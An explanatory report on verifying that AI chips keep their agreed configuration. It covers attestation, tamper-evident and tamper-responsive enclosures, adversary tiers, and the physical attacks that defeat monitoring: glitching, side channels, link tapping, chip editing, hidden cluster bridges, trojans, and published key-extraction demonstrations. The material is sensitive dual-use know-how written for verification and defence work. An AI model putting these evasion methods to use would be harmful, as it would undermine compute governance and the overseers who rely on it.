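# Inspecting and monitoring AI chips to detect physical tampering

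## What does it mean to keep an AI chip in its agreed configuration?

AI chips are processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of machine learning. Developing a leading model takes thousands of them running for months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the reasons governments find chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large clusters use noticeable amounts of power, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and the calculations chips perform give a rough measure of what an AI developer is doing. The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and researchers have sketched treaties under which rival states would limit or disclose how they use theirs.

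Configuration integrity means that a machine has the agreed parts, wiring, firmware and safeguards, with nothing added, removed or altered. Rules on AI chips often depend on the chips staying as they were when someone approved them. A cap on training, for example, is hard to enforce if the owner has disconnected the meter. The owner keeps the chips in its own building, staffed by its own guards and technicians, and may have strong reasons to alter them. Inspection and monitoring are ways to check the configuration without relying on the owner's word. Some of the technology is already on the market, such as chips that sign statements about their own software, but much of the rest exists only in research papers.

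### The anatomy of an AI rack

A current example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of AI hardware from the American chip designer NVIDIA, now in full production. Its basic part is the Rubin GPU, which has 336 billion transistors on two large pieces of silicon, with 288 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package. NVIDIA mounts two of these GPUs and one central processor (CPU) on a board it calls a superchip. Two superchips go into a compute tray, a shallow drawer that also holds cooling, power delivery, network cards and a separate processor for the operator's networking, storage and security services.

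A rack has 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, which pass data between the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*. The compute trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. At the back, a "spine" of 5,000 copper cables, with a combined length of more than two miles, connects the trays so that the GPUs can work as one machine. The rack can draw over 200 kilowatts.

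A 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 40,000 GPUs on NVIDIA's figures, or some 555 racks. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own chips and GPU memory chips in each rack, so an inspector would face roughly 720,000 chips, in addition to the pumps, power supplies and cables. NVIDIA says the supply chain behind this hardware covers more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, so there are many places where a part could be changed before delivery.

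Technicians also remove and replace parts afterwards. They can slide a superchip board in or out in seconds, and NVIDIA says that assembling a compute tray now takes about five minutes, down from more than an hour and a half in the previous generation. They can also remove switch trays while the rack keeps working. Operators want this because an idle rack costs a great deal of money. But it makes an inspector's job harder, because opening a machine is ordinary maintenance and so isn't evidence of tampering.

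An agreed record of such a machine would first list its chips by serial number and rule out any others, because a cluster could mix approved chips with a few that lack the agreed safeguards and send forbidden work or unlogged data through those. The record would also cover the wiring, since the links between chips determine how large a job they can do together, and an agreement might limit that. It would also have to cover a lot of firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, because several components on one board typically each have their own.

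The agreed configuration also includes three less visible items. The first is the secret keys that chips use to sign statements. If a copy of a key exists anywhere else, a signature no longer shows that the chip made the statement. The second is every sensor whose readings someone relies on. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's older H100 GPU already contains counters for calculations, memory accesses and power use, but that its designers meant them for debugging and that firmware can access them. The third is location, because a chip that meets every other requirement may still violate an export rule if it is in the wrong country.

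The configuration cannot stay fixed forever, because failed parts need replacing and makers issue firmware updates to close security holes. The "agreed configuration" is therefore a starting record plus every change that both sides have since accepted.

### Who has to prove what to whom

The prover is the party that owns or operates the chips and must show that it keeps the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows these terms from computer security. In that paper, the prover may be a company or a whole government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects on behalf of many states.

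In an AI agreement between rival states, each side would probably be both prover and verifier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by the access they require. Satellite images and energy monitoring need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspecting a data centre needs that state's consent. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses automatically, needs prior agreement about the hardware itself. These methods depend on each other. For example, Wasil and colleagues think it likely that inspectors could detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips keep some log of their activity. Inspectors can trust such a log only as far as they can trust that the chip writing it is still in its agreed configuration.

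The problem also arises with export rules, because a government approves the sale of chips to a particular buyer for a particular purpose and then loses track of them. Ansari observes that the American controls rely on being able to check who is using the chips after the sale, and to notice when a shipment moves on through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a government could verify how buyers use exported chips, it might achieve its security aims without banning exports to whole countries.

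An exporting state usually trusts the company that designed the chip and worries about the buyer. In an agreement between rivals, the verifier may distrust the designer and the factory as much as it distrusts the owner. The prover also worries that a monitoring device installed by a rival could be used for spying or sabotage. Mutual inspection, in which both parties examine the same hardware, is a response to the distrust on both sides.

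### What a chip can report about itself

Modern chips already have security features that seem well suited to keeping them in an agreed configuration. The most basic is secure boot. When a device starts, it checks the digital signature on its firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Normally, only the maker can produce a valid signature. Some devices add rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware that has a valid signature but may have known flaws.

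Secure boot keeps unapproved code out, but it tells an outsider nothing. For that there is attestation, a statement about a device's state, signed with a secret key held inside the device. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint; in practice, any change to the data changes the fingerprint. As the device starts, it fingerprints each piece of code and folds the result into a running value:

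$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of code, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the running value after that piece. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the device signs that number together with the final value, and the verifier compares the value with a reference computed in advance from the approved code. The random number stops the prover from replaying an old answer that may no longer be true.

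Confidential computing builds on both features. The processor isolates and encrypts a workload, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it, and attests to the environment it runs in. NVIDIA has extended this from single chips to the whole rack in Vera Rubin. A customer can check the rack's CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers against reference values.

NVIDIA supplies those reference values. That works for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but much less well for a state that regards NVIDIA as an arm of its rival. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover and verifier could create the values together by simulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps the prover's code private. This would remove one reason for distrust, but it would not solve the larger problem that the prover owns the device that signs.

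### Why a signed report proves so little

A valid signature shows only that something holding the key signed a particular string of bits. Any further conclusion is an inference, and an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time can attack that inference at several points.

An owner who extracts the key can produce a flawless report on a different computer, and one who replaces the measuring code can make it return the expected fingerprint, whatever else is running. Baker and colleagues stress the second danger because firmware attests to itself under secure boot, so malicious firmware might conceal that it is malicious. They compare this with compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code) that hide malicious additions to themselves. They propose that inspectors strip sample chips layer by layer and scan the memory that stores the firmware, perhaps only the part that holds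 the first code to run. They still expect ordinary attestation to catch cruder changes.

The owner may be able to change the machine's configuration without touching the signing device. A GPU can correctly report that it runs approved firmware even if someone has added an unrecorded board beside it or rerouted its cables, because the report doesn't cover those parts of the machine.

Secure boot is harder to get around than ordinary software, but Petrie and Aarne (2025) caution in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it does not fully resist physical attack. Attestation works well against an intruder who comes in over the network, but it is close to circular when the attacker has physical access, because the device's report is evidence that nobody has altered the device only if nobody has. Some protection therefore has to come from outside the device's own checks.

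### Evident, resistant, responsive

Engineers build physical protection to do one of three jobs. A tamper-resistant design makes interference slow, difficult or expensive, as a safe does. A tamper-evident design may be quite easy to break but leaves a trace that an inspector can find, as a numbered seal does. A tamper-responsive design detects the interference and acts on it, for instance by erasing keys or disabling the chip. One product can combine all three. ("Tamper-proof", which turns up often in policy proposals, is best read as an aspiration.)

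Which of these protections an agreement needs depends on the kind of cheater it is meant to stop. A reliable trace of tampering may be enough to deter a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. An overt adversary tampers openly and accepts being seen, so a broken seal adds no new information. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is sufficient to verify what chips have done so far, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. To guarantee what the chips will do in future, they argue, the enclosure must also be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets round the safeguards or reaches the keys. Otherwise the owner could break its promise once keeping it became inconvenient.

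*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that would wipe the secrets inside it, including the signing key, when it detected an intrusion. As an option, it could also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The paper proposes keeping this mechanism separate from everything else so that no one could trigger it remotely. A prover would surely insist on that, since a rival could otherwise disable the country's data centres from afar. False alarms would also be costly if a jolt during maintenance could destroy a working GPU.

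Researchers disagree about how strong the protection against tampering should be. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand tampering by states. Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA model rather than absolute tamper-proofing as the standard. Tamper evidence seems the more realistic goal where inspectors have regular access. It suits smuggled chips poorly, because a seal works only if someone comes back to check it, and inspectors can't check a chip they can't find. A chip that disables itself would be much more useful in such cases, if anyone can build one that works.

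### Inside the chip or beside it

Designers also have to decide where to put the safeguards. Safeguards inside the chip, such as secure boot and confidential computing, can observe the code and data directly, but they also inherit every weakness of the chip. Makers design AI chips for speed and rush them to market, and they can rarely repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. To illustrate the cost of replacing chips, Baker and colleagues use the example of 4 million GPUs, about as many as NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Petrie and Aarne estimate that purpose-built safeguards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace unprotected chips in leading AI development.

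The alternative to building monitoring circuits into the chip is to attach separate devices, such as power meters or network taps that copy the data passing along a link. These devices can be simple, both parties can vet the design, and some versions could be added to hardware that is already running. However, they measure the chip's activity only indirectly. A power meter shows how hard a GPU is working, but someone must infer what it is working on, and that inference can be wrong or deliberately misled. An external device is also easier to detach or bypass than a circuit inside the chip, so it needs its own physical protection.

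Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a design that falls between the two. They would seal the AI chip into an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", ideally one with a published design. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. Verification then relies on the enclosure and the guarantee processor instead of the AI chip, so somebody has to check both.

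### One day and every other day

Checking any part of the machine takes both inspection and monitoring. An inspector who opens a tray, compares its parts with the record and examines its firmware can establish that the machine is in its agreed configuration that day. But boards slide out in seconds, so someone could change the machine as soon as the inspector leaves, and monitoring is needed to detect changes between inspections.

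Monitoring is meant to cover the time between inspections. Seals and cameras are meant to detect physical access, while meters and network taps track the machine's activity as it runs. Baker and colleagues also list ways to show that approved firmware has stayed in place, including a counter that rises whenever the chip runs without that firmware, and queries at random moments that the chip must answer quickly. These methods show whether anything has changed since monitoring began, but only an inspection can establish that the configuration was correct at that point. If someone altered a rack before delivery, a camera installed afterwards would not reveal it.

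## Who might tamper with AI chips, and by what kinds of attack?

Hardware security normally protects the user of a device from somebody else, such as a thief or a hacker, but under an AI agreement the user is the main suspect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that most chip security was not designed for this problem. The owner of the chips can spend as much time with them as it likes and has a legitimate reason to open the machines every day. Its choice of attack would depend on how much it fears discovery, what it can afford and how many chips it needs to alter.

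### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary wants to break an agreement while keeping its benefits. For example, a state may want its rival to keep limiting its own training runs, and a company may want to keep its export licence. Discovery would end these benefits, so a covert adversary looks for attacks that leave no trace or could pass for an accident. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to favour firmware flaws because a company that exploits one can later deny having known about it. They also expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, since anyone else might turn whistleblower. But such secrets can be shared quite widely, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the technical changes that let the company's cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

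If inspectors pick machines at random, altered chips will escape detection only if they look untouched or are few enough for the owner to report them as lost. Ordinary breakdowns make such reports somewhat more plausible. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. In a data centre of that size, a few missing GPUs would hardly stand out, but the owner would have to explain the loss of a few thousand.

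An overt adversary doesn't care whether its tampering leaves traces. It can cut enclosures open, destroy chips for practice and assign thousands of engineers to the problem. Only time, money and the other side's response limit it. Petrie and Aarne don't expect such an adversary where the hardware only has to verify compliance, because a state that openly breaks a treaty has no need to fool the verifier.

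O'Gara and colleagues use a third category, "minimally adversarial" settings, in which attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid detection. Most firms under domestic regulation probably belong here. But a party may move from one category to another as its attitude changes. For example, a state could study its chips in secret for years, then openly break the agreement once it had a method that worked on all of them.

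### Companies, non-state groups and states

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by capability. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. He expects them to attack mostly software and firmware, for example by modifying badly protected firmware, disguising a forbidden workload or exploiting a mistake in how a chip checks its licence. Secure boot and signed firmware can in principle counter much of this, and leading AI chips already have both in some form. However, Ansari quotes researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who warn that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

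Well-resourced non-state groups, such as a smuggling network with a workshop in a country that does not interfere with it, could realistically carry out physical attacks on selected chips. Anyone can buy the tools for some of these attacks.

States have access to the specialised laboratories where engineers take faulty chips apart, and can use them to read or rewire individual circuits or reconstruct a whole design. Ansari thinks the more serious danger is that a state might compromise the supply chain and alter a whole production run. He therefore argues that safeguards should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, while safeguards against states should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

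The tiers are a useful guide to what is typical, but their boundaries aren't firm. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) assumes that the main adversary is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Such a project could presumably rent or build the kind of laboratory that Ansari associates with states. A company may also be working for a government.

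### One device or thousands

The number of chips an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's aim. Petrie and Aarne consider four situations: domestic regulation, checking a treaty, enforcing a treaty, and protecting AI systems from theft. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers set during training, may need to compromise only one device. The thief could be an outsider or a rogue employee.

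Someone who wants to escape a limit on computing would have to alter far more chips, because unlocking a dozen GPUs would gain them almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take thousands or even millions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs for 56 days to train its V3 model, and Meta used about eight times as many for Llama 3.

Faking a chip's location falls somewhere in between. A chip can show roughly where it is by signing replies to servers in known places, which measure how long each reply takes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who copies the chip's key to another device could leave that device in the approved country to answer for the chip. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract a key from each one. A secret that all chips share is far more dangerous. For example, one way to lock a chip after tampering is to cut off its access to firmware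 it needs to run. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every such device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### Disturbing a chip or listening to it

In fault injection, or "glitching", an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply or circuits to cause an error that makes a security check give the wrong answer. Attackers often do this to start the chip with firmware that its maker never signed. The attacker has to open the machine. A fairly ordinary electronic tool may be enough, but harder targets may require a laser. Glitches often fail, and the attacker has to repeat the work on each chip. The disturbance may leave no mark, so inspectors would look for signs that someone had opened the machine or altered the firmware. Designers can defend against glitching by adding circuits that detect disturbances and by varying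 the timing of important checks.

Petrie proposes a more radical defence, in which each AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks". Each block would stop some essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence. Attackers usually need to succeed only once, but here they would have to disrupt thousands of separate circuits without damaging the useful ones beside them. Petrie calculates that even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but the design still exists only on paper.

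A side channel is an unintended physical signal, such as power use, radio emission or timing, that carries information. A chip's power use can vary slightly with the data it handles, so someone who measures it closely may be able to work out a secret key. The tools for this are on sale, and O'Gara and colleagues report that machine learning has helped attackers defeat some established defences. Measuring these signals may leave no trace on the chip, so it's better to prevent the leak than to look for evidence afterwards. Designers can make a calculation take the same time whatever the key is and even out the chip's power use. A secure enclosure also keeps measuring equipment at a distance.

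Ansari doubts that these protections would fit into Petrie's blocks, which have about 40,000 transistors each, given how much space the protections take up in smartcards and payment terminals. This objection is weaker for side channels than for glitches, because Petrie's main type of block contains no secret. It only checks signatures, which it can do with a public key. Attestation can't avoid secrets in this way, because a chip that signs statements must hold a private key.

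### Tapping the links between components

Data also travels between the processor, memory and network cards, and an attacker who opens the machine can attach a device that reads or changes it. In 2025, academic teams broke the confidential computing of server processors with inexpensive devices attached to their memory links. A modern GPU's memory traffic is less exposed because its fast memory sits in the same package, but its traffic with CPUs, network cards and other GPUs still has to leave the package.

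Once someone has designed such a device, they can copy it, so the method scales better than laboratory work. They still have to install one in each machine they want to read. An inspector who opens the tray may see the extra part, unless the owner removed it before the visit.

The owner could also use this position to deceive a monitoring device. Petrie and Aarne discuss plugging a verifier's device into a spare expansion slot to read the GPU's memory. The data would pass through several other components before reaching the device, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify it there.

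The main defence is to encrypt the traffic and have the receiving chip check that nobody has changed it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that, for an H100, protecting all traffic on its fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and protecting all traffic with its own memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead, but operators who track idle time closely would notice a loss of even a few per cent.

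### Opening up the silicon

An attacker with a laboratory can remove a chip's packaging and work on the circuit itself. Very fine probes can pick up signals inside the chip. A focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material at microscopic scale, can change the wiring, perhaps to bypass a safeguard or reset a counter. These attacks require expensive machines and specialists, and a mistake can destroy the chip.

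Progress in chipmaking helps the defender in some ways. Petrie notes that features on the most advanced chips are now smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Designers can also put security circuits right next to essential ones, so that any edit risks breaking the chip. But O'Gara and colleagues observe that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper. Banning these tools would be impractical because chipmakers need them to find faults in their own products.

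Editing a chip leaves physical evidence, though an inspector may have to take the chip apart to find it. The usual safeguard is a tamper-responsive enclosure.

### Swapped machines and hidden cables

Some attacks need hardly any equipment. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final buyer and sent the servers on in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the company claimed to store the servers. Some of the replicas were in a warehouse when the manufacturer audited it in August 2025. Prosecutors say one defendant and a broker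 used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

That defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, who is a defendant, denies the charges.

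The case doesn't fit well with the idea that commercial actors mainly attack software. If the allegations are right, the defendants didn't need to defeat the chips' security features, because the chips were no longer there. The case also shows why inspectors shouldn't rely on labels. A replica can't run, so an inspector who switched on the machines and checked that each one could produce a signed statement would have exposed the fraud. A register of serial numbers would help too, since the same number might appear in two places.

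A more careful cheat could mix real and substitute parts. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They suggest "component pairing", in which parts compare identifiers and stop working if the combination is unapproved. A physically unclonable function (PUF) could make the identifier harder to forge, because it derives a secret from tiny random manufacturing differences between parts.

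The owner could also change the wiring without tampering with any chips. Petrie and Aarne describe hidden "bridge devices" that join clusters the owner has declared as separate. Installing one takes access to the data hall and some network equipment, and one bridge might connect thousands of chips. The bridge might not have to carry data often. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

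Inspectors can look for an extra cable, and network taps may pick up unexplained traffic. Petrie and Aarne also propose a way to make undeclared connections useless. The owner first declares which devices may send data to which others. Each device's guarantee processor, the small monitoring chip in their design, then creates a temporary encryption key and gives it only to the declared recipients. Other devices can't read the data if they receive it. But all the recipients hold the same key, so someone who broke into one of them could read the sender's other traffic and perhaps forge it.

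### Chips altered before delivery

A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. It could, for example, make the chip ignore a limit when it receives a particular signal. The attacker needs access to the design files, the factory or the packaging plant, but may never have to enter the data centre. A change to the design ends up in every chip made from that design.

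*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of how engineers look for such flaws, warns that those introduced before manufacture can remain undetected until the chips are in use. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip's complexity, which protects it from laboratory attacks, also makes trojans harder to find.

Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then dissecting and imaging a random sample of finished chips. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier that distrusts the designer needs both steps, because images can show that a chip matches its design but not that the design has no backdoor. They add that a dishonest designer could misstate a chip's performance without altering the chip, which would distort any estimate of how much training its owner had done.

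In an agreement between states, the safeguards themselves could be compromised during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state subject to the rules may help design or make the hardware that checks compliance. It could add a weakness that only its own engineers know about, such as an enclosure that fails against one type of laser. Petrie and Aarne think this may be very difficult to rule out. A cruder method is to divert some AI chips before the safeguards are attached, which would be harder if the safeguards were part of the same piece of silicon.

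### Interfering with seals, cameras and sensors

The owner can attack the monitoring equipment itself instead of trying to hide tampering from it. The owner's staff might replace a seal, block a camera or cut the power to a sensor, using tools that range from very simple to highly specialised. They would have to defeat each seal separately, but all the cameras in a hall may depend on one recording system, so a single attack on that system could affect them all.

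Petrie and Aarne accept that people have reportedly broken some older seals, including ones from the Cold War, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. They recommend several layers of protection. Each sensor should be able to trigger a response independently, so that an attacker can't stop them all by disabling one part, and a battery should keep the sensors running if someone cuts the power. Each device could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and the verifier would investigate if one failed to arrive, so an attacker would gain little by silencing a sensor. This only works if faults are rare, because a verifier who receives false alarms every day will eventually ignore them.

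Cameras can also provide evidence after the event. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, and the Department of Justice published stills when it announced the charges.

The table below summarises the eight classes of attack.

| Attack | Part it touches | Access and equipment | Does it scale? | Possible trace | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
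| Fault injection | Power supply or circuits during a security check | Open machine; commercial tools or a laser | Poorly, chip by chip | Signs of opening; altered firmware | Glitch detectors, repeated checks, enclosures |
| Side channels | Power use, radio emission or timing | Close measurements with commercial tools | Chip by chip, unless chips share a secret | Often none | Circuits that leak less, enclosures |
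| Tapping links | Connections between components | Open machine; sometimes inexpensive devices | Moderately, machine by machine | An extra part while it is in place | Encryption, authentication, inspection |
| Probing or editing | Circuits inside the chip | Specialised laboratory | Very poorly | Physical damage, perhaps visible only on dissection | Tamper-responsive enclosures, sample dissection |
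| Swapping or counterfeiting | Whole machines or their parts | Warehouse or data hall; simple tools or a workshop | Well | Conflicting identities; machines that do not run | Signed identity checks, component pairing, registers |
| Hidden links | Wiring between machines or clusters | Data hall; network equipment | Very well, as one link may join thousands of chips | Extra cables; unexplained traffic | Wiring checks, network taps, encryption for declared devices only |
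| Hardware trojans | Chip design or production | Design office, factory or packaging plant | Very well, across a production run | Hidden circuits in the affected chips | Design audits, imaging of sample chips |
| Interference with monitoring | Seals, cameras and sensors | Data hall; simple to specialised tools | Poorly for seals, better for shared systems | Damaged seals; missing footage or signals | Overlapping sensors, backup power, regular status signals |

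### When the verifier is the attacker

The prover's fear of spying and sabotage is reasonable, because a verifier's monitoring device sits next to sensitive machines with the owner's permission, so the verifier doesn't have to break in.

Petrie and Aarne consider two forms of sabotage. In the first, a signal or timer might trigger an obvious breakdown, perhaps during a crisis. In the second, the device could introduce occasional errors that slow AI development but look like ordinary faults. They compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

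Off-switches add a danger because many chips would depend on whoever issues the licences. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuing keys could permanently disable the chips, and one who stole a copy could approve unlimited use. He recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against spying with a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Licences could then enter a data centre, but no data could leave by the same route. A data diode doesn't help with a monitoring device that has to send reports, so designers must limit what those reports and the device's side channels can reveal.

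People have objected to this kind of hardware before. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted phone calls once they had established their authority. Concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues think AI monitoring could face similar resistance, especially from governments and armed forces. They also worry that developers who fear leaks to competitors might rush to stay ahead, even if no leak happens.

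An honest prover and a cheating one may both refuse a monitoring device and give the same reason, which makes it hard for a verifier to tell them apart.

### Do laboratory attacks scale?

Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips individually would be economically implausible even for a very capable state. If he is right, safeguards can tolerate some successful attacks, as long as an attacker needs many chips.

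Cost alone may not prevent tampering. Petrie's hypothetical project has a budget of $1 billion for tampering with 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip on top of the purchase price. A buyer who could get unrestricted chips legally would have no reason to spend that, but a group with no other way to get usable chips might.

Time is a bigger obstacle. If a laboratory could alter one chip a day, ten laboratories would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to alter 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume AI chips remain in service for about three years, so the first altered chips would be close to retirement before the last were ready. A covert adversary would also have to explain why so many chips were away from their racks. Ansari's claim therefore seems sound for attacks that need skilled work on every chip.

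Studying a few chips in a laboratory could help an attacker defeat many more. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might find a flaw in the safeguards' logic and then exploit it across all its chips. Even a physical method may become routine once specialists have worked it out, as the reported conversion of graphics cards on assembly lines suggests. O'Gara and colleagues propose using several different chip designs, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all, and repairing known flaws in each new generation, so that attackers would have to start again every few years.

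Supply-chain attacks do scale, but only a few parties can carry them out. A Chinese company that buys NVIDIA chips has little opportunity to plant a trojan in the design. The American government would have a much better opportunity, as would the Chinese government with Huawei chips. A state is therefore more likely to use a trojan to remove a limit on its own chips, or to sabotage a rival's, than to evade another country's export rules.

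Tampering at scale also increases the attacker's risk of discovery. If every chip in a production run contains a trojan, any chip that inspectors dissect will contain it, and finding it once makes the whole run suspect. An attacker could reduce the risk by altering only some of the chips, but would then have fewer compromised chips to use.

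## Do the chips' own security features survive physical access?

How badly physical access undermines attestation depends on which attacks the makers designed their products to withstand and on what researchers with physical access have achieved.

### Checking a GPU server from a distance

Suppose a verifier wants to check a server in a data centre it cannot visit, and the server has an Intel or AMD CPU and GPUs from NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell generations, which preceded Rubin. The verifier needs a report from both kinds of chip. The software that requests the GPU's report runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's owner can't read or alter it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, treats the CPU as the "trust anchor"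 for the whole system.

The process depends on a root key, which NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. A chain of certificates lets an outsider confirm that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA product. Intel and AMD certify their CPUs in a similar way. The verifier has to assume that nobody has extracted the key from the chip and that no copy left the factory.

When the GPU starts, secure boot checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, and the GPU records fingerprints of the firmware and settings. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The CPU also fingerprints the software it loads into the confidential virtual machine. The verifier assumes that nobody disturbed either chip, for instance by glitching, during these checks.

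The software in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a fresh random number. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU puts that number in a report with its measurements and signs the report with an attestation key. The CPU signs a separate report about the virtual machine. The verifier has to assume that the GPU's report came from this server and that nobody forwarded the random number to a GPU elsewhere.

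Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values. In the setup Intel documents, Intel's online service checks the CPU's report and an NVIDIA service checks the GPU's. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results, including whether the random number matches and whether the measurements agree with the approved ones. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted traffic only after these checks. The verifier must still assume that nobody has added hardware the measurements don't cover, and that nobody will open the server later.

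A comparison can fail even without an attacker. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warned that older drivers did not recognise the repair and reported a mismatch. Under an AI agreement, that mismatch could look like tampering unless the chip's record included the repair. NVIDIA's service also has a drawback for a prover that distrusts the United States, because using it gives the company the prover's internet address and each GPU's unique identity, according to NVIDIA's privacy notice.

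### What the makers promise

In NVIDIA's technical documentation, Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, attempts to replay old data and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing is meant to counter. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and attacks that only stop the machine from working. This is a more modest claim than the slogan NVIDIA uses to advertise its attestation services, "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

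The basic attacks include attaching a device to the link between the CPU and GPU, or to the server's main memory, to read the data passing through. The GPU encrypts everything it sends or receives over the CPU link, but the main memory belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA leaves its protection to Intel and AMD. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt memory to stop passive attacks, such as reading memory chips that someone has removed, but explicitly exclude active tampering with the memory link. NVIDIA's goal therefore covers a type of attack that Intel and AMD don't promise to stop.

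Researchers who build on this technology often adopt the same limits. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about an AI model and how it was produced, assumes that the H100 GPU is trustworthy and excludes attacks in which someone physically swaps one GPU for another. Software researchers can reasonably leave these cases to others, but an AI agreement would need someone to cover them.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

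Three academic demonstrations in 2025 tested those cases. Each required physical access to a server and used a small device on the link between the CPU and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for less than 50 euros. It worked against Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects parts of a program, and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. Keysight (2025), an electronics testing company, reports that AMD's security processor certified a virtual machine containing a backdoor as genuine. The attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, which a maintenance worker might have, and KU Leuven says the attack can be carried out without leaving a trace.

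WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also affected Intel servers with DDR4 memory and could expose the keys that SGX uses to sign reports. Members of the same team then extended the work to DDR5. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign any report they liked. They also extracted other secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

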